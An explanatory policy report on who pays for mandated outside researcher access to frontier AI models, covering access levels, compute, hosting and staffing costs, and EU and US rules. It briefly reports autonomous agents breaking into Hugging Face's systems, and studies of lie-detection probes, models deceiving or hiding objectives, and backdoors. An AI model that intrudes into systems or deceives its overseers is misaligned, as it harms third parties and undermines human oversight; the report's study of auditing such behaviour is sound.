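# Who pays for mandated researcher access to frontier AI models

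## What deep research access is and who can demand it

Researcher access to frontier AI models means that people outside an AI company can study the models it has trained. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. US bills define it by the amount of computing used to train it, typically more than 10^26 operations. The company that trained the model, called the developer, usually keeps its weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) on machines the developer controls. Everyone else uses the model through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the model and receive replies. This is enough for some research, but other research needs the developer to provide deeper access, which costs money for computing time, machines to run the model on, and employees to set up and guard the access. Lawmakers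 in the EU and the United States have started to write rules that require developers to give outsiders access, and under any such rule someone has to pay these costs.

### From prompts to weights

Black-box access means only sending inputs and reading outputs. It suits the study of behaviour, such as counting a model's wrong answers to a thousand questions, or checking whether a large model can do three-digit addition when smaller models in the same family cannot. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, interviewed 12 AI researchers and coded 66 AI safety papers for the access each one used. They found that most work on evaluating models needed little more than black-box access, provided the researcher could automate the prompts and afford enough of them.

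Deep access is anything past that point. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the shallowest form of deep access shows researchers the score the model gives every possible next token. Researchers can use these scores to compute how likely a rare and harmful answer is, whereas with prompts alone they have to generate thousands of replies and hope that the answer turns up.

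Some researchers also need versions of a model without safeguards. Developers train models to refuse some requests and place filters around them, so researchers can't tell from a refusal what the model could have done. To measure how much a model could help with a cyberattack, researchers need a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the refusal training, with the filters turned off.

Fine-tuning is further training on data that the researcher picks. Researchers need it to test, for example, whether a small amount of new training brings back behaviour that the developer's safety training had suppressed. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees had a project about how models respond to fine-tuning and said it could not go ahead without a practical way to fine-tune them. Openly released models did not solve the problem, because fine-tuning the largest of them was too costly and complicated. Some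 projects also need a custom loss function, the researcher's own formula for what the training should penalise.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes between the prompt and the reply. Researchers can use them to detect lies. They record activations while a model gives honest and false answers, train a small classifier (a probe) to tell the two apart, and then run the probe on new answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) did this on four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download), varying how much of the model's internals the probe could use. Access to the first hidden layer they opened made the crucial difference, and more access did not always help on kinds of lies that the probe had not trained on. Researchers can also change activations while the model runs. They copy one component's activations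 from a run on one input into a run on another, and if the answer changes, that component affects the answer.

Full weights allow all of this and any other computation the researcher can write. Researchers typically need them for interpretability, the attempt to explain how a model arrives at its output, when nobody knows beforehand which part of the model matters. One interviewee told Bucknall and Trager that for such work "you'd need everything". Bucknall and Trager also say that an outsider with comprehensive access to activations can approximately reconstruct the weights without great difficulty, which helps to explain why developers guard both.

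Bucknall and Trager's count of the 66 papers shows how the depth a field needs has steered its researchers towards particular models:

| Field of research | Model built by the authors or their organisation | Model behind an API | Openly released model | Several routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (getting a model to do what its users want) | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
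| Robustness (reliability under attack or in unfamiliar conditions) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

No alignment or interpretability paper relied on an API alone. Access varied with affiliation as well as field. Of 37 papers by researchers at private firms, 26 studied a model built in-house, compared with one of 18 academic papers. Seven interviewees, all with academic posts, said that the access they could get decided which projects they took up. The sample leans towards industry, since Bucknall and Trager began with the publications of five AI organisations and added papers that cited them. It dates from April 2023, so it is best read as a record of what researchers lacked at the start of the closed-model period. Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" with scores, fine-tuning, stable model versions and families of related models. They left out activations and weights because they considered these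 too sensitive and the methods that use them too immature.

The vocabulary most useful for current rules comes from Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They sort access into black-box, grey-box (a partial view of the internals, plus fine-tuning) and white-box, and then combine model access with two other things an outsider needs, information and time:

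- Access Level 1 (AL1) gives prompts and replies, including the model's written reasoning, helpful-only versions and the option of switching filters off, with basic information about training data and safeguards, for at least 20 business days.
- AL2 adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and a fuller account of the developer's own tests.
- AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients (the signals that steer training), custom loss functions and the developer's complete internal test reports, for more than 20 business days.

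Charnock and colleagues classify the helpful-only version as black-box access because the outsider still only sends prompts. But an ordinary customer cannot get that version, and a developer that supplies it has to guard it, so its cost should be counted with deep access. Nothing on the AL3 list involves handing over the weights; the outsider works through an interface or on the developer's premises.

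In January 2026, the access that outside evaluators received was well below the top level. Judging from public documents, Charnock and colleagues thought AL2 was clearly feasible for developers, but they knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box access on a closed model. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that private arrangements may have gone further.

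### Researchers, evaluators and government testers

People who argue about access often confuse three kinds of outsider. A researcher chooses the question. An evaluator tests a model or company against a question set by a law, contract or agreement. An auditor is an evaluator who checks compliance. A government tester works for a public body and investigates what the state wants to know. The same outsider may change roles. For example, a university laboratory that tests a model under contract is an evaluator until the contract ends.

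The literature does not always separate the groups that might get access. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), by the British security think tank RUSI, covers evaluation companies and independent researchers together and leaves out regulators and law enforcement. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) separates governments and their AI safety institutes from trusted auditors and industry partners, and both from research communities.

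The groups differ in the access they receive. When autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation consisted of three people working for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigators had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and worked under terms that let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. This was a fairly constrained evaluation, and its terms would have been no use to a scientist with their own question about how such agents come to cooperate. Government testers have received more access. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety filters and details of how the safeguards work.

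Researchers who set their own questions mostly get discounted use of commercial products. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) catalogues ten academic access programmes that were open to applicants in September 2026, six of them run by frontier developers. Six of the ten grant credits, two grant seats (user accounts), one offers a mixture, and the one public programme allocates computing time. Credits and seats make black-box research cheaper, but they don't give researchers deeper access than other customers have.

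### What the law requires as of December 2026

No law in force in the EU or the United States gives independent researchers a right to deep access to a frontier model. Existing rules either offer researchers shallower access or give deep access to someone else.

The closest thing researchers have to a right to demand deep access is the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online services. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Act, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties that include data access for vetted independent researchers (Mondaq, *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, 2026). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation applies to ChatGPT's search function. Vetted researchers may request platform data (Search Engine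 Journal, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, 2026). The Commission will have to settle, through its supervision, whether a request could cover data about the model behind the search function. Access to activations, fine-tuning and weights seems a long way off.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring deep access. Its signatories commit to giving external evaluators "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues take to mean at least AL1. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-AI laws centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Even the reporting duty is narrow. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger it under California's SB 53.

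Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would require reviews by independent verification organizations, which are licensed private bodies that assess a developer's safety measures. Anthropic's rival draft would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department. Both would give evaluators a right of access, but neither would directly give one to researchers pursuing their own questions.

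Proposals for mandated research access differ in what they would require. In GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* (2022), Toby Shevlane suggested that governments could require any model deployed at scale to be open to outside study, and that developers could issue researchers special logins with deeper access than customers have. The US government agency NTIA, in *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, pointed to the Digital Services Act as a regime that already requires researcher access, and recorded calls for a safe harbor protecting research into AI risks from legal liability. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) recommends that policymakers and research institutions press for a standard "Research Use" addendum to developers' terms of service. A safe harbor or an addendum would remove a legal obstacle but would not give researchers access to a model's internals.

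Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring large developers to release small "analog" models, scaled-down versions trained in a similar way to their largest models and distilled from them. Researchers would get full weights, but only for the small models. The value of this access depends on whether findings from a small model also hold for the large one. Upadhyay and colleagues cite evidence that safety and interpretability methods do carry over, but Bucknall and Trager's interviewees found that some behaviours they wanted to study did not occur in small models. Both can be true, since a method may transfer even where a behaviour is missing. In that case, analog models would serve some research agendas well and others hardly at all.

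### Four bills and the possible payers

Suppose a legislature did create such a right. Using it would produce four separate bills.

Computing time is the most visible cost. Each prompt costs something to process, and measuring how often a model misbehaves may take a great many prompts. Deeper access can lower this bill, because token probabilities carry more information per query than a sampled reply does. Goyal and colleagues describe an "exchange rate" between model access, data and computing. In their experiments, more queries and a larger probe mattered more than deeper access for estimating a classifier's bias between two groups, but deeper access was decisive for catching a developer that passed off a reply to one input as the reply to another. These results do not translate into prices, because both tasks used small classifiers that the team had trained itself. "Compute" also meant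 only the size of the auditor's probe, at most 200,000 parameters, and excluded the expense of running a frontier model. Charnock and colleagues doubt that the trade works in general, because some faults, such as hidden backdoors, are very hard to find from outside however much else the tester receives.

Hosting means running the model so that others can use it. A commercial API already does this for the public version. Researchers may also need a separate service with stronger security, or may need the developer to keep an old version running after replacing it so that others can repeat their experiments. If the developer releases the weights, whoever downloads them does the hosting.

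The developer's staff and security are a third cost, and the hardest to cover with outside money. Employees have to vet applicants, negotiate confidentiality terms, set up time-limited accounts, log what visitors do and answer their questions. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer may have few people with experience of this work, and that those people may have no time for it. They suggest that common standards and a dedicated liaison would help, but the liaison's salary would add to the cost.

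The last item is the researcher's own time, including time spent getting permission from their own institution. Lavinda won a free 25-seat workspace from a developer and asked her university for permission to use it. After 18 days she had received only an automatic ticket. This is a single case, and she was reporting on her own experience, but she did spend the time, and no access programme pays for it.

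The possible payers are the developer, the researcher's university or grant funder, the industry as a whole through a levy (a compulsory charge on a group of companies), and the public. Public money can flow through testing institutes or through schemes such as the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that gives researchers computing time, data and models. Evaluators could also charge fees to the companies they examine. Payers may contribute computing time or model credits instead of cash, and no single payer has to cover all four bills. A credit grant, for example, covers computing time but leaves the university to pay the researcher's salary.

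## What the access costs

Of the four bills, computing time is the only one with a public price. Companies that sell access through an API charge per million tokens, at one rate for input (the text a customer sends) and a higher rate for output (the text the model writes). A study costs:

tasks × attempts × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Suppose researchers want to know how reliably an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line, can fix 500 software bugs. Results vary between runs, so they run each task five times, for a total of 2,500 attempts. Each attempt uses 2 million input tokens at $4 per million and 100,000 output tokens at $20 per million, which comes to $10. All 2,500 attempts cost $25,000.

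Input makes up most of this bill because an agent sends the record of its work back to the model at every step. Providers therefore offer a discount for cached input, which is text the model has just processed and the provider has kept in memory. The table recalculates the example using the list prices that *TraceBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, used in August 2026. The last column assumes that 90% of the input is cached and ignores any fee for writing to the cache.

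| Model | Input, cached input and output price per million tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with 90% of input cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5 / $0.50 / $25 | $31,250 | $11,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 / $0.50 / $30 | $32,500 | $12,250 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 / $0.20 / $12 | $13,000 | $4,900 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | $0.30 / $0.059 / $1.20 | $1,800 | $716 |

So the same study could cost under $1,000 or over $30,000, depending on the model and on how well the software reuses the cache.

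Rare behaviour costs more to study. To estimate how often a model does something, with a standard error of a tenth of the true rate p, a researcher needs roughly 100 ÷ p replies. If the model misbehaves once in 1,000 replies, the researcher needs 100,000. At GPT-5.5's prices, with 1,000 tokens in and 500 out, each reply costs two cents and the study costs $2,000. If the model misbehaves once in a million replies, the study costs $2 million. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that token probabilities reduce the need for repeated sampling. When the answer of interest is one fixed sentence, a researcher can multiply the probabilities of its tokens and get the rate almost for free. The saving is smaller when the model could phrase the answer in thousands of ways.

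### What researchers have paid

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran 21,730 agent attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or a little under $2 per attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) analysed a slightly larger version of the same data, in which 242 agent runs cost about $46,000. Testing one agent on the full selection of benchmarks cost a median of roughly $800 in API fees.

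Harder tasks cost more. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, costs several hundred dollars. One pass over SWE-bench Multimodal costs over $2,200 with the most expensive of three frontier models. These prices are for a single run of a single agent, and a study usually needs dozens of runs.

The most detailed recent cost figures come from mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt each at 68 unsolved conjectures. Bloom, a mathematician, selected them from his online catalogue of problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Each attempt could use up to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the conjectures and the other four models settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of this run at roughly $20,000. Further attempts with Astra, some with bigger budgets, raised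 its total to five conjectures and the total spending to over $220,000.

Most of that money went to failed attempts. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, which ran the benchmark, lists what the solutions cost, and the full paper lists every successful attempt. The 14 successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each and less than $4,600 together, about 2% of the total. Another 172 attempts, on 56 of the conjectures, produced no solutions. Nobody could have known in advance which attempts would succeed, so a grant that covered only the successful ones would not have paid for the research.

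Evaluators can spend less by running fewer or shorter tests. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) tested successive halving, in which evaluators try every agent on a few tasks, drop the weaker half, and spend the savings on testing the rest. On SWE-bench, this met the study's selection target at 6.6% of the cost of testing everything, provided evaluators could check the cost of a run in advance. Agents' costs are usually unknown until they finish, and the advantage shrinks without those checks. *EarlyEval* predicts from an agent's first steps whether it will succeed, so evaluators can stop early. Both methods suit people who want to rank agents, but a researcher looking for a rare failure late in a long run can't stop early because they need to see the late steps.

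### Why the bill grows at the frontier

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running models on three benchmarks by multiplying the tokens they used by the lowest available prices between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but the cost of running the best model available at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

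Token prices can fall while the newest models become more expensive to run, because the best models are larger and write much longer chains of reasoning before they answer. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, token prices fall tenfold but a small improvement in the score takes a hundred times more computing, so the newest model costs ten times as much to run. They found that a pass over GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had a median cost of eight cents among models that offered the best score for their price, while some models cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

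If both trends held for another year, repeating the $32,500 GPT-5.5 study would cost $97,500 to $585,000 on the next frontier model and $3,250 to $6,500 on a model as good as GPT-5.5. I would not base a budget on these projections.

The estimate for the newest models rests on five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, and for SWE-bench Verified the data are too thin to rule out flat or rising prices for a given score. For anyone designing an access scheme, the direction of change matters more than the exact rate, because a fixed grant buys more and more work on last year's models but less and less on this year's.

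### Hosting

The cost of hosting depends on the size of the model. Its weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it, so:

chips = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory per chip, rounded up

cost = chips × hourly rate × hours

The weights of an open-weight model with one trillion parameters fill 1,000 gigabytes when each parameter is stored in one byte. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs eight chips, which leaves some room for the text it is processing. Rental rates vary by provider and contract. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, eight chips cost $24 an hour, $576 a day and about $210,000 a year. At $6, these figures double. Storing each parameter in two bytes, which loses less precision, takes at least 15 chips. Servers usually hold eight, so the host would rent 16 and pay twice as much.

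The server has to be paid for whether or not anyone sends a prompt. If researchers use it for one hour in ten, each token costs them ten times what it would on a fully used server. Commercial providers avoid this by serving thousands of customers on the same machines, but they can't do that with a special research version of a model.

Fine-tuning needs even more memory because the chips must also hold the values used to update each parameter. A common rule of thumb for retraining the whole model is 16 bytes per parameter. A trillion-parameter model would need 16,000 gigabytes, or 114 chips, which cost $342 an hour at the same assumed rate. Methods that train only a small add-on to the model avoid most of this cost.

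Outsiders can't do these calculations for a closed model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne note that developers often omit architectural details from their technical reports for competitive reasons. A regulator checking a developer's claimed hosting costs would need the developer's own figures.

### Storing activations

Researchers who study a model's internals often save its activations and analyse them later. The storage they need is:

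width × bytes per number × layers × tokens

Width is how many numbers a model computes for each token at each layer. In *Llama Scope* (2024), a project on an 8-billion-parameter model, a token of text takes up 2 bytes and its activations at one layer take up about 8,000 bytes, 4,096 times as much.

In a larger model with 100 layers, a width of 10,000 and two bytes per number, activations from one billion tokens would take up 20 terabytes for a single layer and 2,000 terabytes for all of them. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storage would cost $400 a month for one layer or $40,000 for all 100.

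For *Gemma Scope* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into features people may be able to interpret. Activations for eight billion tokens, taken from one point in one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model, filled about 100 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes). Storing them for every point in every layer of that model and a smaller one would have taken about 17,000 tebibytes. The researchers calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than running the model again to regenerate them. For *Llama Scope*, researchers lacked the storage and generated activations as they went.

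*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) reports that reusing a smaller set of activations several times cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 in its experiments. An autoencoder can't learn a feature that never appears in the activations it trains on, so a researcher looking for rare features would save less.

Moving the data is harder than paying for the disks. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the single layer in the example above would take nearly two days to transfer, and all 100 layers about half a year. Training one autoencoder at full speed on the *Gemma Scope* model already required reading more than a gigabyte every second. A developer also has a security reason to keep the activations in its own building, since they can help an outsider reconstruct the weights. The developer's machines would then store the data and run the analysis, whoever pays for them.

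Narrower questions need far less storage. For their lie-detection test, Goyal and colleagues reduced each reply to 256 numbers at each of six depths in the model. At four bytes per number, 3,000 replies take up about 18 megabytes.

### Staff, secure rooms and lawyers

The developer's own costs are mostly fixed. It needs engineers and a secure place to work before the first researcher arrives, and each project then adds vetting and legal work:

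cost per project = yearly fixed cost ÷ projects per year + vetting and legal cost of one project

No developer appears to have published these amounts, so the figures here are assumptions that only show how the formula behaves. Suppose four employees cost $400,000 each per year, a secure room costs $1 million a year to run, and each project needs $20,000 of vetting and legal work. The fixed cost of the staff and room is $2.6 million a year. If one team uses the room at a time and each visit lasts 20 business days, the minimum at the lower levels in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, the room can host about 12 visits a year at about $237,000 each. If remote access let the same staff support 100 projects a year without the room, each would cost $36,000.

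That difference is the reason to build technical systems for remote access. Beers and Toner's *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) says that existing routes typically involve lengthy legal agreements, a secure physical facility or tight limits on the questions researchers can ask. It describes software from the nonprofit OpenMined that replaces some of this. At the video platform Dailymotion, outside researchers wrote their code against mock data, the company reviewed it, and the code then ran on the real data. The researchers saw only the results, which spared both sides an extensive legal review, though someone at the company still had to read each proposal.

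A trial with the UK's AI safety institute and Anthropic went further and used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from whoever runs the machine. The institute supplied biology questions and Anthropic supplied the model. Both approved the test code, and the enclave produced a certificate that it had run only that code. After setup, the evaluation took under two hours. But the model was GPT-2, a small public model from 2019. Beers and Toner say that scaling up to the largest frontier models "will require significant engineering work", but they don't estimate the cost.

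Bucknall, Trager and Osborne also note that the enclave trial covered only benchmark testing, that the institute could see the model's architecture, and that the trial would not have supported research on a model's internals. They point out that evaluators have secrets of their own, such as test questions that lose their value if the developer trains on them, and that an ordinary API lets the developer record every prompt. One of their suggestions is a neutral intermediary who watches both sides, which needs no new technology but adds another organisation to pay.

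### List price, marginal cost and scarce chips

Suppose a developer lets a research team run the GPT-5.5 study from the table for free. The access is worth $32,500 at list price, but the developer's marginal cost, the extra money it spends because of the study, is lower by an unpublished amount. If that cost were 40% of the list price, the developer would spend $13,000. If the study ran overnight on chips that would otherwise sit idle, the developer would pay for little more than the electricity.

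When every chip is busy, the developer has to turn away a customer who would have paid $32,500 or delay its own research, which it may value more highly. The gift then costs the value of whatever the developer gave up. Any of the three amounts can be correct for the same tokens, depending on the day.

The list price can also change while the work stays the same. OpenAI had not published GPT-6 Astra's prices when Adamczewski and Bloom ran their test, so they calculated costs using the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and attempts that had stopped at $300 had actually used $545 to $572. One disproof was dropped from the official score because its corrected cost was $405. With the same correction, the roughly 65 attempts that ran out of budget cost more than $35,000 in total, compared with the $20,000 quoted for the whole run.

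If a law required developers to give researchers a fixed dollar amount of access at list price, a developer could shrink its real contribution by raising its prices. A duty counted in tokens would avoid that, but the rule would have to name the model, because a token from a large new model takes more computing than one from a small old one. Regulators could roughly estimate marginal cost from the prices of open-weight models, which Gundlach and colleagues expect to be close to the cost of the chips because anyone can host the models and compete. These prices are only a guide for closed models of similar size, and developers of closed models don't disclose their size.

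Leicht (2026), in *Cut Off*, makes the strongest case for counting scarce chips as a cost. He argues that access to a frontier model is zero-sum because each additional user takes up computing that someone else could have used, whereas a software company could sell one more licence at almost no cost. He points out that leading developers repeatedly run short of computing, cut back what they offer and, in Anthropic's case, look for spare capacity at data centres, including a rival's. He doesn't expect efficiency gains to help, since they make last year's capability cheap while the newest becomes more expensive, and Gundlach and colleagues' figures support this. He expects tokens to go to those who can pay or who can turn them into revenue, which would leave most academics among the last to get access.

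Leicht writes about companies and countries, and his examples show that shortages happen but not how often. "Zero-sum" is accurate for a busy hour on a fixed stock of chips but less accurate over a year, when a developer can schedule research for quiet periods and add capacity. Building more data centres is one of Leicht's own remedies. Researchers can often wait until the weekend for their results. A mandate that let developers choose when to run the work would cost them less than one that promised immediate access, though it would not help a researcher who needs to work with the model interactively.

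### Whether data and computing can replace access

If prompts are cheap and deep access is expensive, it would help to know when more prompts can replace deeper access. Goyal and colleagues measured this tradeoff using a probe in place of an auditor. They varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries it got and how many parameters it had. Access started with the model's output, then added its raw scores, and then its hidden layers one at a time, beginning with the layer nearest the output. They ran each combination with 64 random seeds. Combinations with the same accuracy show how much of one resource can replace another.

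In the fairness audit, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap can be calculated from the model's outputs alone, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

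The manipulation audit, in which a developer passed off the response to one input as the response to another, gave the opposite result. The substitute always flipped the classifier's prediction but looked plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given only the prediction, the probe scored about 0.5, however many queries or parameters it had. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

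The lie-detection audit tested a probe on four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models labeled statements true or false, under instructions either to be truthful or to deceive, and the probe was used to detect the lies. It reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the AUROC by at most 0.035.

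The extra 2,900 transcripts would cost about $12 at GPT-5.5's prices if each used 200 input tokens and 100 output tokens. They nearly made up for the missing layer, but no amount of data in the experiment got the probe to 0.98 without it. For Mistral's model, more data could make up for the missing layers. The reply text alone gave an AUROC of 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so a rule based on tests of one model could demand too much or too little access for another.

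The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. They were close to guessing when a model under pressure from a harmful request gave a different answer than usual. More transcripts often made this worse, probably because the probes learned the peculiarities of their training lies, so paying for more of the same data would not fix the problem.

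How much of this applies to frontier models depends on the task. The small classifiers had 865 parameters and took five numbers as input, so the finding that 100 queries were enough doesn't show how many would be enough for a model that takes whole books as input. The reasons behind the results should carry over better. An average of outputs is visible in the outputs at any scale, and a bare yes or no can't reveal which input produced it. A long written reply can, because it usually mentions what it is replying to, so that kind of manipulation may be easier to catch in a chatbot than in these classifiers.

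The lie-detection results come from real language models, but these were smaller than frontier models and lied mostly because they were instructed to. A frontier model that deceives for its own reasons might leave different traces, and the poor results on unfamiliar lies are a reason to expect that. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier auditing game in which a team with a language model's weights and training data found a hidden objective that a team with only API access missed. This supports deep access, but the game doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

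Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should set access, data and computing together for each audit objective. This can work for an auditor, whose objective comes from a law or contract. But their method requires a target to measure and examples with known answers to determine which resources are enough. A researcher who examines a model's internals to find out what is there has neither, and so can't show in advance that a cheaper combination of resources would be enough.

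## Developers give access free of charge

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay. The company opens its model because a rule requires it or because it has promised to. Outside researchers apply, and somebody decides whether they qualify. The developer then gives them an account or a room to work in, runs the model on its own chips and answers their questions, all free of charge. It absorbs the computing, hosting and staff costs, so these don't appear in any public budget. Researchers cover their own time unless somebody pays for it separately.

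### The free-access duty in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the providers of models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Providers can show that they meet these duties by signing the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

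The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains two duties relevant to access, one that applies before a model goes on the market and one that applies afterwards.

Before release, signatories have outside evaluators test the model for systemic risks. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, sound information security and a willingness to keep commercial secrets. Signatories give them access, information, time, "adequate compute budgets" and engineering support. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests. Access can extend to activations, gradients and raw scores, but only "as appropriate".

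A signatory can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when it has searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the model's risks. The second is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. While the Code was being drafted, the think tank interface proposed outside assessment by default, with a failed four-week search as the only exemption. The final text has the same search period but adds the larger exemption for similar models.

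The word "free" appears in the duty that applies after release. To help monitor a model on the market, signatories give "an adequate number of independent external evaluators with adequate free access". The access covers:

- the most capable version on the market, with regard to the risk in question
- that version's chain of thought (its written reasoning), if available
- the matching version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, and its chain of thought, as available

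The signatory may provide access through an API, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights. It pays for hosting in every case.

An evaluator counts as "independent external" if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and reach their conclusions free of its control. Evaluators apply, and the signatory chooses among them using criteria it must publish, so developers decide who evaluates their own models. An academic with their own question could apply if the question bears on a systemic risk. The chapter names four such risks that every signatory must consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linguist who wants to know how the model represents grammar has no obvious way to get access. The chapter mentions supporting scientific study with academics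 only as an example of a monitoring method.

The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" but not "adequate". The list of computing budgets, staff and days gives "adequate" some meaning before release, but the free-access clause has no such list. A developer that admitted 20 evaluators and let each run the $32,500 study of software bugs from the previous section would provide access worth $650,000 at list price. Another developer could admit three evaluators, cap each at $1,000 and provide only $3,000 of access, which the clause doesn't plainly rule out.

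Under the glossary, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to their three access levels. They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for a step change or when the decision to release depends on the results. The Commission is not bound by their proposal.

The free-access duty also ends when the developer retires the model, since it covers only versions on the market and post-market monitoring stops at that point. A team that needs the old model a year later to repeat an experiment cannot claim free access under this clause. The exemption for similarly safe models also applies here, and the developer judges whether a model meets the conditions.

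The Code's protections are stronger once evaluators have access. Signatories may not train on evaluators' prompts and results without permission, and they may not retaliate, legally or technically, against people who test in good faith and publish. Barring exceptional cases, they can delay publication for at most 30 business days after learning of the findings. An academic negotiating alone would struggle to get these terms.

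Developers that don't sign the Code of Practice must still comply with the AI Act, but they may use other appropriate methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Article 55 of the Act requires them to evaluate and adversarially test their models but does not explicitly require them to give outsiders access. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, reads the law more strictly. In an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act itself. On her reading, a non-signatory that tested such models only in-house would breach the Act.

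### Access ordered by the European Commission

The European Commission can also demand access itself, from both signatories and non-signatories. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the provider's documents are not enough. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Its request for access must state the legal basis, purpose, deadline and fines for refusing.

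Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may ask for the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and everything the provider's own employees can see. It can also set minimum speed and throughput, and make the provider switch off logging of the Commission's activity. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

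Neither Article 92 nor the Implementing Regulation specifies who pays for this access. The provider has to supply it, and no text entitles it to a refund, so the natural reading is that the provider pays for the chips, the engineers and the secure connection. Guaranteeing a minimum throughput could be expensive when chips are scarce. The only limit is that the access has to suit the evaluation's objectives.

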